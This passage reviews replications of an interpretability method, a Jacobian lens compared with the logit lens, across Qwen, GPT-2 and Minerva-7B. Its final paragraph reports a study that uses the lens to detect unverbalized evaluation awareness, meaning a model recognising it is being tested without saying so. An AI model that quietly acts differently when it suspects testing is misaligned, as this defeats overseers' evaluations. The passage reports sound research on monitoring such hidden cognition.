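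*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) is the most favourable replication. It reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. The review finds the evidence from multi-step questions convincing but recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. The lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens, and some intervention results have simpler explanations. For example, removing a direction may just stop the model from writing certain words, which changes the rest of the text.

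*J-Lens: A failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) found the opposite in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. It compared how highly the two lenses ranked the model's own next word, and the logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, even though it averages over later positions, which should have helped.

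This result may not carry over to newer models. It comes from a self-described beginner who fitted the lens on at most 150 sequences and notes that the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. Predicting the next word is also different from finding an unstated intermediate fact. But one check showed that the average depends heavily on which positions it includes, since leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the typical rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408.

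On Minerva-7B, the two lenses performed much more alike. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts where the model had relevant knowledge but didn't state it. The Jacobian lens found 25 such prompts, and the logit lens found 21 of those. Because the lenses differed on only four prompts, the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.125).

Results can also depend on how the analyst turns the ranking into a prediction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict when a model would produce a marker of evaluation awareness, which is the model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's readout had a median AUC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, barely better than guessing (0.5). A longer list of words raised the median to 0.717, although one benchmark stayed near chance. Both readouts used the same averaged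 Jacobian, so a poor score for one word list doesn't show that the information is missing from the hidden state.
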